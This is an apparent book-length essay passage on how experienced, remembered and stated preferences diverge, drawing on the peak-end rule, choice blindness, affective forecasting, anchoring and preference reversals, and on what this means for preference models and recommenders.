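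The sample was small, and the researchers replaced two students who picked one trial for that day but the other for a hypothetical return visit. The result therefore describes only people whose answers were consistent over a few minutes.

### Duration neglect and the peak-end rule

*Duration neglect* is the finding that the length of an experience has little effect on how good or bad people later judge it to have been. The *peak-end rule* predicts that judgement by averaging the feeling at the most intense moment and the feeling at the end.

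Suppose a patient rates her pain once a minute, from 0 to 10, during a short or a long version of the same procedure.

| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in each minute | 4, 7, 8 | 4, 7, 8, 5, 3 |
| Sum | 19 | 27 |
| Peak-end average | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5 |
| Ordinary average | 6.3 | 5.4 |

The long version is worse to live through, because it adds 8 points of pain and takes none away. But the peak-end rule predicts that the patient will remember it as milder. A system told to minimise the sum would choose the short version, and one told to minimise the pain she reports afterwards would choose the long one. The second system could also improve its score by adding a minute at a pain of 1, which would lower the peak-end average to 4.5. Adding an hour at that level would give the same score, so the score would not favour the shorter addition.

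Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat it as almost a matter of logic that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse overall. For example, if someone has a painful injection every day, nine days of injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections. This seems like a good reason to judge an experience by the sum of its moments.

As the last row of the table shows, the long version also has a lower ordinary average, so a patient who averaged all her minutes would prefer it too. The same is true of the cold water. Both examples show people neglecting duration, but neither shows that they attend specifically to peaks and endings. Comparing the short version with its reverse (8, 7, 4) would be a better test, because the sum and the ordinary average stay the same while the peak-end average drops from 8 to 6.

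### Pain in hospital

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) looked for the same pattern in 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. Those judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. The colonoscopies took from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad.

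Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Kahneman and colleagues report that doctors and nurses, who had not seen the patients' ratings, also judged the procedures by their worst and final moments. In another experiment, people read series of discomfort ratings supposedly given by someone else. With all the numbers in front of them, they judged 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. If a developer hired people to score such records, the scores would probably contain the same error, and a model trained on them would learn it.

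Patients with gentler endings may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their memories. To address this, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary or a prolonged colonoscopy. In the prolonged version, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The staff opened the envelope with the assignment only at the final stage, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then.

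| | Ordinary | Prolonged |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Average length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Had another colonoscopy in the following years | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved patients' memories of the procedure by about a tenth. Whether it made them more likely to come back is much less certain. The difference between return rates of 48 and 53 per cent could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings. Some patients also had no medical need to return.

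The trial's figures hardly show that patients preferred more pain, though people often cite it as a case of this. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 99 for the ordinary procedure and 97 for the prolonged one. Leaving the instrument in can't have reduced any patient's total pain, but on average it added less than a minute, too little to show up in the comparison. The trial is good evidence that a mild ending improves the memory of a painful procedure, but the cold-water experiment is a clearer case of people choosing to suffer more.

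It also provides stronger evidence for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.10 with the length of the procedure, 0.33 with the final pain, 0.44 with the peak pain, and 0.56 with the average pain over all minutes, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

### Longer and more varied experiences

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from many experiments and found similar results. The correlation between peak-end scores and later judgements was 0.58, which is large for psychology, while duration had almost no effect. But people's average feeling during an experience predicted their judgements about as well as the peak and end. A model that already includes a person's average feeling may therefore gain little from the peak-end rule.

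A procedure or a film has an obvious end, but the end of a month is harder to define. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analysed 131,575 reports that 1,889 people made during their everyday lives. They found that peaks and endings had too much influence on people's later judgements of their well-being. The size of the effect depended on the wording of the question and on whether the "peak" was a single moment, a day or a week. Neubauer (2020), in *How was your day?*, found that evening ratings agreed fairly well with the average of ratings made during the day, with a slight tilt towards the worst and latest bad feelings. In a study of holidays by Simon Kemp and colleagues (2008), the most memorable or unusual 24 hours predicted remembered happiness better than the peak or the end.

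Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2009 that people do take duration into account when they judge something familiar, such as their commute. Ruth has had dozens of late evenings, so when she says on a Sunday that two hours is too long, she may well be taking duration into account. The experiments with cold water and colonoscopies give little reason to dismiss her judgement as duration neglect.

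### Remembered holidays and the wish to repeat them

Most preference models learn from what people choose, and people often choose by remembering how something went last time. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) followed 41 students on holidays of 4 to 11 days. Seven times a day, a handheld computer prompted them to report how they felt and whether they were enjoying the break. The students answered similar questions two weeks before they left and four weeks after they got back. A week later, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again.

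Students studied by Wirtz and colleagues remembered both more enjoyment and more bad feeling from a holiday than they had reported at the time. The researchers suspect that people forget the uneventful stretches. Students who had felt better during the holiday were more eager to repeat it, but their reports from the time no longer helped to predict this wish once the analysis included how they remembered the holiday. Their expectations also seem to have influenced their memories, independently of what happened.

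A study of only 41 students could easily have missed an effect of momentary feeling. The students also stated a wish without having to book anything. They reported their memories and their wish only a week apart, so a passing mood could have affected both. The colonoscopy trial partly makes up for these weaknesses by recording what people did. Among patients who ranked the procedure as the worst of the eight experiences, 45 per cent had another colonoscopy, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the least bad. The pain patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they came back.

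If this holds for videos, a model trained on repeat choices learns which evenings people remember well. Suppose Ruth rates her enjoyment every 20 minutes for two hours. On Monday she gives six 5s. On Tuesday she gives 3, 3, 9, 3, 3 and 7, because one video was hilarious and the last was good. Monday has the higher total, 30 against 28, but Tuesday has the higher peak-end average, 8 against 5. If she chooses by memory, she will want another evening like Tuesday, and the model will correctly predict that. Agarwal and colleagues' method would have the same problem, since it treats a delayed return to the app as a sign that the last visit was useful.

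### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

Kahneman at first held that an experience should be judged by how it feels from moment to moment rather than by how people remember it. In "Back to Bentham?" (1997), he, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin argued that the value of an experience is the sum of how good or bad each moment is, weighted by how long it lasts. They assumed that improving one part of an episode always improves the whole, whatever the rest is like. In 1999, according to Wirtz and colleagues, Kahneman called people's later reports a "fallible estimate" of what they had actually experienced.

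Kahneman's own experiment is a problem for anyone who wants to settle the matter by asking a well-informed person. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a doctor who could add some milder pain to the end of a procedure just to improve the patient's memory of it. If the doctor describes the plan beforehand, few patients will agree to it. But patients who have been through both versions will mostly ask for the longer one, and we normally think that experience informs people better than a description does. The philosopher John Broome discusses the doctor's dilemma in *More pain or less?* (1996). The dilemma is also a problem for Brandt and Railton, who both appeal to what a person wants once informed, because two ways of informing the same patient lead to opposite answers.

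David Velleman rejects the assumption that a person's well-being over a lifetime is the sum of their well-being at each moment. In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), he compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by contentment. One divorces, happily remarries, and regards the first marriage as a dead loss. The other stays, and the couple build a good marriage on what they learned from their troubles. Velleman thinks the second life may be better even if every year feels the same in both, because later events have given the bad years a different meaning.

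Someone who thinks only the sum matters can reply that the second person looks back with more satisfaction, which adds pleasant moments to that life. Velleman's example is meant to rule this out by stipulating that the two lives feel equally good. But we can't easily be sure we have imagined them that way, so the example is weaker than it seems. Still, many people would choose the second life for themselves, and if only the sum mattered, they would be mistaken.

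Ruth's evenings could go the same way. If she later trains to restore bridges, the videos will have been the start of that, though this won't change how much she enjoyed them at 11:40. No measurement that night could have included their later significance. But Velleman's argument doesn't justify the students' choice of the long trial. The half minute of warmer water left a better impression, but it didn't make the previous minute worthwhile or change what it meant.

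In "Against Narrativity" (2004), Galen Strawson denies that all people experience their lives as a narrative, or that they need to in order to live well. He describes some people, including himself, as "episodic", meaning they have little sense that the self they are now existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. If he is right, a system that tried to give all its users a satisfying life story would serve a want that some of them don't have.

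Strawson could be right about this and still choose the long trial, because he can compare two cold-water trials without a life story. Harari's "narrating self" covers both the quick judgements people make after an event and the accounts they give of their lives. The pain experiments measured only the quick judgements, so they don't show that people's accounts of their lives depend on peaks and endings, or that these accounts are a poor guide to what is good for them.

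By the time of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman no longer thought that a theory of well-being could rest on momentary feeling alone. People care a great deal about how they will remember things, and he thought the theory couldn't ignore what people want. He didn't want memory to decide everything either, because it neglects how long an experience lasts. LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide, summarises his example of an operation during which the patient is awake and screaming, followed by a drug that removes all memory of it. Kahneman's informal impression was that most people are fairly indifferent to this prospect, as if the pain belonged to a stranger. But the patient would still be in agony, and it would be terrible for a surgeon to withhold an anaesthetic because the patient wouldn't remember it. This seems enough to show that good memories can't be the only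 standard.

One could let people choose which kind of happiness to put first. In *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, Mogilner and Norton (2018) asked 1,145 Americans to choose between happiness they would feel from moment to moment and happiness they would feel when looking back. For their whole life, 79 per cent chose moment-to-moment happiness, compared with 65 per cent for the next year, 48 per cent for that day and 49 per cent for the next hour.

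People might choose memories for the next hour because they can enjoy them soon. Mogilner and Norton tested this by asking other people about an hour in the last year of their life, and the result was 54 per cent, close to the figure for the next hour. In another study, students were less likely to choose momentary happiness for their spring break when they saw the week marked on a calendar of the whole year, which made it look short, than when the calendar showed one month.

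The question was abstract, and Chinese and Japanese participants' answers did not clearly differ between an hour and a life. But if a system asked the Americans which happiness to aim for, their answers would depend on the period it mentioned. If it asked Ruth about each evening separately, she might choose good memories nearly half the time, yet want her life as a whole to feel good as she lived it.

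### Two measurements of one person

The student with his hand in the water is the same person who later chooses a trial. He has answered one question repeatedly with a dial and another once, afterwards. The "two selves" are therefore not two parties with rival interests, each entitled to a share. Giving each a weight, as Pettigrew does with a person's present and future selves, would count the same 90 seconds twice.

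Remembering also happens at particular moments and can be pleasant or unpleasant, so it matters too. In the worked example, the long procedure adds 8 points of pain. Suppose the patient later thinks back to it for a minute on 20 occasions, and each time the thought is half a point less unpleasant than it would have been after the short version. She gains 10 points, so the long procedure is better for her even on Kahneman's original view. If she never thinks about it again, the long procedure is worse for her. The experimenters did not record how often people thought back, so we can't tell from their results which case is more common.

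The students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort, which contradicted their reports at the time. At least one of the two accounts was wrong, because there is a fact about which trial hurt more. This reasoning applies less well to someone who had a wet and tiring week in a tent and would gladly go again. They may be thinking of the friends they made, which a question about their mood at three in the afternoon would not pick up.

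If choosing the long trial is simply an error, people should stop choosing it once someone points out the error. Wirtz and colleagues, citing a later paper by Kahneman, say that participants still preferred the long trial after researchers explained the difference. Yet Kahneman and colleagues don't believe that anyone who had spent 60 seconds in the water would turn down a dry towel for 30 more seconds of gradual warming. They didn't test this prediction, but it is very plausible.

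If they are right, a student would choose the long trial in advance and want to stop after a minute. Ruth has a similar conflict between what she plans at nine and what she wants at 11:40, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives priority to the plan. But in the cold-water trial, following the plan leads to needless pain, which the student would avoid by acting on the momentary preference for a towel.

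## Experiments on how well people know what they want

The students with their hands in cold water were judging something they had already felt. A developer who distrusts clicks will usually want to ask people about things they haven't experienced yet, and why they want them. The answers can be wrong in two ways. Suppose someone asks Ruth whether she would like a channel about chess. She may dislike chess but say yes to seem clever, in which case a better question might bring out her real preference. Or she may never have thought about it, and form a view in the two seconds before she answers. In that case she had no preference to report, and she might have given the opposite answer just as honestly if the question had been slightly different.

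*Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), a lecture for economics students, covers both problems. The difference between them matters for prediction, because a model might find a preference that Ruth can't put into words, but if she has no preference, the most it can do is predict what she will say.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe a study they ran as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

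In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. One pair, "ocean–moon", hinted at the brand Tide. Across eight such cues, learning the pair doubled the frequency of the answer it hinted at, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

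Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would, instead of finding the cause by looking inward. They admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. An expert's guess would therefore have been a poor substitute for asking the participants.

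These experiments can show that a cue influenced a group, but not which people in it were influenced. If a cue raises the share of people who give an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway. When they explain their answer by saying "my mother uses Tide", they may be right.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests the wrong thing. Interviewers asked people what caused their decision, but introspection could at best make them aware of the act of deciding. A shopper may know that she felt each pair in turn and settled on the last one, without knowing that the order swayed her. This seems right, and it means the study doesn't show that people are ignorant of what they want. But the objection doesn't make people's stated reasons reliable data. If the shopper says that the last pair had the finest weave, she is wrong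 about the stockings as well as herself. She also had no reason to prefer any pair on quality before the interviewer asked her to pick one.

### Reasons that people can report

People are much better at judging what drove their choices when they have weighed the relevant features themselves. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices.

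In the two studies of homes, the correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86, and for films it averaged 0.57. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 on average. Around half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent named the right method, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

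Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers saw every choice, but their correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. A recommender is in much the same position as these observers. However, the criterion was itself a statistical model's estimate from the choices, so a computer running the same model would have scored perfectly by definition. The comparison is good evidence that people know something about their choices that human onlookers don't, but it doesn't show whether they know more than a machine.

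The study's results are compatible with those of the stockings experiment. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the screen listed every attribute. None of those attributes was an item's position, which had influenced people's choice of stockings. People seem to know fairly well which factors they weighed, but have a poor sense of what else influenced them. Ruth could probably say correctly that she cares more about jokes than about picture quality, but she would be less reliable about how much autoplay affects her.

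### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to study such explanations one person at a time. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

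People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when their later comments were counted. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked less alike. Most people went on to explain why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had. A few fitted the original choice instead, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling. Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*. It also occurs with tastes and smells. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall 2010) reports that people detected no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

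But people can notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped 8 of 30 choices between pictures on a screen. Their 41 participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, once they knew about the trick, they picked out 84 per cent of the swapped pairs from a sheet and rarely picked an unswapped pair. Their pupils had also widened more at swapped pictures than at others, even when they said nothing. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine later said they had thought the false outcomes were part of it.

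Older experiments contain hints of the same thing. The 87 adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported about 10 per cent of swaps at the time but more than half in retrospect. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, the figure rose from 19 to 61 per cent once the researchers counted later reports. But 60 people in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* detected only 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces, even counting later reports.

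Grassi and colleagues used no sleight of hand and left each picture up for five seconds before asking about it, which gave their participants a better chance of noticing. We therefore can't conclude that everyone in the original experiment was only being polite, but the study does show that the 13 per cent is a poor measure of how many people noticed. Whether participants were fooled or playing along, someone collecting their explanations to train a model would get fluent reasons for choices the participants didn't make.

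Some people in the newer experiment described their choice as a toss-up. Someone who barely prefers one picture loses little by accepting the other, so they may misreport their reason without misreporting any real preference. But explaining the choice may then create a preference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, investigated whether a swap affects later choices and ratings. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that people can come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. If a researcher asks them again at that point, they will accurately report a preference that the experiment gave them.

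### Forecasts of one's own feelings

Even people who know what they want may wrongly predict how it will feel to get it. Psychologists call such predictions *affective forecasts*, and Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have done much of the research on them. In a study with Elizabeth Dunn, they asked college students to predict how happy they would be a year after moving into a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. The students expected a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy.

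Wilson and Gilbert call this overestimation the *impact bias*. One cause is that a person imagining the bad dormitory thinks about the dormitory and not about the friends, classes and meals that will fill most of the year. Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans made less extreme forecasts of how they would feel after a win or a loss if they had first written down what else they would be doing in the following days. Another cause is that people underestimate how quickly they will get used to things.

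Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and artifact* that much of the error in people's predictions of their happiness comes from how researchers ask the questions. Researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general", then later ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the event. People may take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of the event, in which case the two answers measure different things.

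Researchers surveyed 394 students before and after Barack Obama's victory over John McCain in 2008, comparing how happy they expected to be if Obama won with how happy they later were. McCain's supporters predicted very little happiness, at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9. Those later asked how they felt about Obama's victory were about as unhappy as they had predicted, while those asked about their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted. Across supporters of both candidates, forecasts correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result but only 0.30 with happiness in general. Part of the 0.89 correlation arises because students knew which candidate they supported. In a follow-up with other students, at least three quarters of those who got the "in general" question said they had understood it to be about the election.

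Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies covering 9,870 participants. The figures below give the average overestimate in standard deviations, where 0 means no bias and 0.8 is large.

| What researchers asked about actual feelings | Right after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| "How do you feel?" | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| "How do you feel about the event?" | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 estimate differs clearly from zero. The 0.37 estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with any bias from zero to 0.78.

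Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the analysis in *Accuracy and artifact* left out many contrary studies, classified studies badly, miscoded some of them, and merged conditions that experimenters had designed to have opposite effects. These criticisms, and a correction the journal published to the paper, are reasons for some caution about its exact figures. Still, both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect how they feel in general.

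Which forecast matters depends on the decision. Ruth can probably judge whether she will regret a late night when her colleague brings it up, but she may well exaggerate how much worse her whole day will be. In both cases she has a preference and reports it accurately. The students also wanted the better dormitory, but partly because of a false belief, so theirs is a mild version of the bleach case. A system could tell them the missing fact and let them choose.

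### Prices from a social security number

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec looked for preferences that people form only when asked. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), they showed business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay it, and then stated the most they would pay. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could lead to real purchases.

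Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. But nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant sound. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for more than those who had first considered 10 cents, but both groups asked for more when the sound lasted longer.

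These findings are a problem for a preference model because each person's answers fit together, so they could pass a consistency test such as Samuelson's and look like the product of a settled preference. The model could learn that Ruth wants twice as much for sixty seconds of noise as for thirty, and correctly predict her price for forty-five, without learning anything about what the noise was worth to her before someone mentioned a number.

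In 2006, the same three researchers found cases in which people did not seem to know whether an experience was good or bad. They asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them $2. Both groups then learned that the reading was free. About 35 per cent of those asked about paying wanted to attend, compared with about 8 per cent of those asked about being paid.

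Other economists have found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers only weakly affected the prices people put on ordinary goods and gambles. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds and also found a smaller effect than the original. People may well have some idea of what a keyboard is worth to them. It is much more plausible that they make up their valuation on the spot for something unfamiliar with no usual price, such as an hour of a professor reading poetry.

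### Two bets in the wrong order

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

When choosing between a safe bet and a long shot, many people took the safe bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people often asked more for the long shot. This is called a *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the finding with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it in 1979 but confirmed it.

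Suppose Martin chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot for $5. If those prices reflect what the bets are worth to him, he values the long shot more than the bet he chose over it, so no single ranking of the bets fits both his choice and his prices.

Slovic and others took this as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. Naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws it to the chance of winning. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. If Martin asks $5 for the long shot but chooses $4.50 in cash over the bet, his price is too high by the standard of his own choices. People's overpricing of long shots explained most of the reversals.

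That makes many reversals look like misreports. People have a fairly stable preference between the bets and the cash, and naming a price distorts it. But this argument assumes that choices show what people prefer, and someone who trusted prices instead could say that the choices were distorted. We would have good reason to trust the choices if several other ways of asking agreed with them. If each method gave a different but stable answer, it would be better to conclude that Martin has no single preference between the bets.

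### A stranger's report

An imperfect outside predictor is still useful if it does better than the person would alone. In "The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice" (2009), Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Wilson tested one other person's experience as a very simple predictor. Women students each predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man, then went on the date and rated how much they had enjoyed it. Some made their prediction after seeing the man's photograph and profile. Others saw only the rating that a previous woman had given her own date with him.

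The women who relied on the stranger's rating were off by about half as much as those who used the profile, but most of the women believed the profile was the better guide. Those who used the profile had to imagine the date from what it told them about the man, while the woman who gave the rating had actually been on one.

A little arithmetic shows why this can work and where it stops. Suppose women's ratings of a given man scatter independently around a common average, with a standard deviation of *s*. If one earlier woman's rating serves as the forecast, the average squared error is *s*² + *s*², because both women differ from the average. With the mean of *n* earlier ratings it is

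*s*² + *s*²/*n*

If *s* is 10 points, the typical error (the square root of this) is about 14 with one earlier rating, 11 with four, and 10 with a very large number. A woman whose own predictions are typically off by 12 points should therefore rely on four strangers' ratings over her imagination, but not on a single stranger's. More ratings can't bring the typical error below 10, because she still differs from the strangers. Giving more weight to similar people, as in the table of Ruth's ratings, is meant to reduce that remaining error.

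The women were students at one university, so their tastes may have been unusually alike. Knowing that the previous woman rated the man 80 might also move a woman's own rating closer to 80, which would make the forecast look more accurate than it was. The forecasts were judged against enjoyment reported right after five minutes with the man. A stranger's rating may predict that enjoyment well but be much less useful for predicting whether a woman would want to marry him.

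### Thinking about reasons and choosing worse

Wilson and colleagues (1993) found that having people think harder about a choice, which seems a natural remedy for poor forecasting, can backfire. They let students choose a poster to take home from two art prints, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters. Before choosing, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about something unrelated.

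In an experiment by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students chose a poster from a set of art prints and humorous posters. Of those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked the posters, 36 per cent chose a humorous one, compared with only about 5 per cent of the others. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters on average. Wilson suggests that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to fit them. It is easier to say why a caption is funny than why a painting of water lilies is pleasant to live with.

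When they chose, the students really did prefer the humorous poster, and they took it home. But that preference depended on an exercise they soon forgot, and their ordinary liking for the art came back. So a reflective preference can be a worse guide to a person's later satisfaction than what they wanted at first, and we can't simply equate it with a real interest.

The experiment was small, and a few minutes of writing about posters is a narrow kind of reflection. Ruth's reflection on Sunday was different because she was weighing mornings and evenings she knew from long experience. Reflection may help most when the things that matter are easy to state, such as the rent and size of a home, and least when they are hard to put into words. This could limit Klingefjord and colleagues' method of interviewing people about their values, which relies on what people can say about their reasons. A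 simple precaution would be to ask the same people again a month later, when they have forgotten the interview.

### Whose values decide what a person "really" wants

If Ruth can't reliably say which of her wants is the real one, a developer may hire other people to label them. Experiments in "Value Judgments and the True Self" (2014), by the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe, suggest how these labellers will decide. The researchers asked some people about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and coaches others to resist it, but is attracted to men. They asked others about a Mark who believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable, but has negative feelings about same-sex couples.

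Mark's feelings accepted same-sex relationships in one story, and his beliefs did in the other. In both, liberals leaned more than conservatives towards seeing the accepting part as his true self. Their answers didn't consistently favour his considered beliefs, where Watson's theory might place the true self, or his gut feelings. Newman and colleagues also found that people are more likely to think someone's true self has emerged when they see that person's change as being for the better than when they see it as being for the worse. Later research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues found a similar belief in a good true self among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

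These findings are a problem for anyone who treats observers' judgements as data about Mark. They don't settle whether he has a true self or where it lies, because they are about the observers. Suppose a company pays ten people to read Ruth's messages and label what she really wants at 11:40. Eight of them admire early risers and answer "sleep". Their agreement makes the labels look reliable, and a model trained on many such labels may predict new ones very accurately, but ten night owls might have labelled the same messages the other way.

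The early risers may be right that sleep is better for Ruth, whatever she wants. But that is a claim about what is good for her, so it needs evidence about her health and her evenings and shouldn't be treated as a finding about her preferences. The company could check which kind of claim its labellers are making by giving them the reverse case, in which Ruth plans to stay up and study bridges but keeps giving in to the urge to go to bed. A labeller who answers "sleep" in both cases may only be recording an opinion about sleep.

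## Tests of models that predict a person's answers and choices

A company that doesn't trust its labellers could score its model against Ruth's own answers instead. The best-known test of this kind, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model estimated people's scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook, and Facebook friends judged them by answering a questionnaire about them. The model's estimates correlated with people's own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments.

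In Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends*, Kosinski said the computer had done better than most friends and family at judging personality. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed ten Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. Harari repeats these numbers in *Homo Deus*. The average user had about 227 Likes, so the model would typically have beaten a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

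Predicting better than a friend is also a low standard. A prediction with a correlation of *r* has a typical error √(1 − *r*²) times that of guessing the average for everyone. The model's error was 83 per cent of that baseline and the friends' was 87 per cent, so most of the error remained in both cases. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of predictions from Facebook data, found a lower average correlation of 0.34, which leaves 94 per cent of the error.

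### What the questionnaire can't settle

The main comparison scored predictions against the person's own questionnaire. If Ruth describes herself as tidy and the model predicts that she is untidy, the model loses points even if her flat is a mess. A perfect score would mean that the model had reproduced her description of herself, including any mistakes. This also put the friends at a disadvantage, because the model had learned from other people's questionnaires how people with certain Likes describe themselves, whereas a friend who has seen Ruth's flat may report what it looks like.

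Youyou and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison, which tested how well the judgments predicted things outside the questionnaire, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgments did better than the friends' and, for some outcomes, better than people's own personality scores.

This result shows that Likes contain information that a personality score leaves out. It doesn't show that the model was more accurate about people than they are about themselves, because it was compared only with the score. Suppose the outcome is whether Martin smokes. His answers about how talkative and anxious he is predict that poorly, and a Like for a brand of rolling tobacco predicts it better. But Martin knows whether he smokes, and a fair comparison would have included his own answer to that question.

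*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* reports that personality scores inferred by a chatbot were less distorted by people's wish to look good than questionnaire scores were. But the chatbot's scores had lower predictive validity, meaning that they were worse at forecasting an outcome outside the test.

### Jokes and speed dates

Jokes make a better test, because the person can read one and say how funny it was. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues compared how well a recommender, strangers, friends and relatives could predict which jokes people would find funny. *It's No Joke*, which excerpts an article by Dina Gerdeman in Forbes, describes one contest with 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. According to Valley News (2016), each person rated jokes and guessed their partner's ratings. The recommender had used ratings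 from 454 people to learn how a person's ratings of four jokes relate to their ratings of the rest. The partners guessed well, but the recommender did better, as it did in several further contests with thousands of people.

Part of that lead may come from information about the jokes rather than about the individual. The recommender has 454 people's ratings, so it can estimate very accurately how funny each joke is to people in general. A husband has to guess this from his own reaction, even if he knows that his wife can't stand puns.

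Researchers can use speed dating to separate general patterns of attraction from attraction particular to a pair, because each person meets several others. Suppose Ruth and Lena each meet Ivan and Omar and rate their attraction to each man from 1 to 9.

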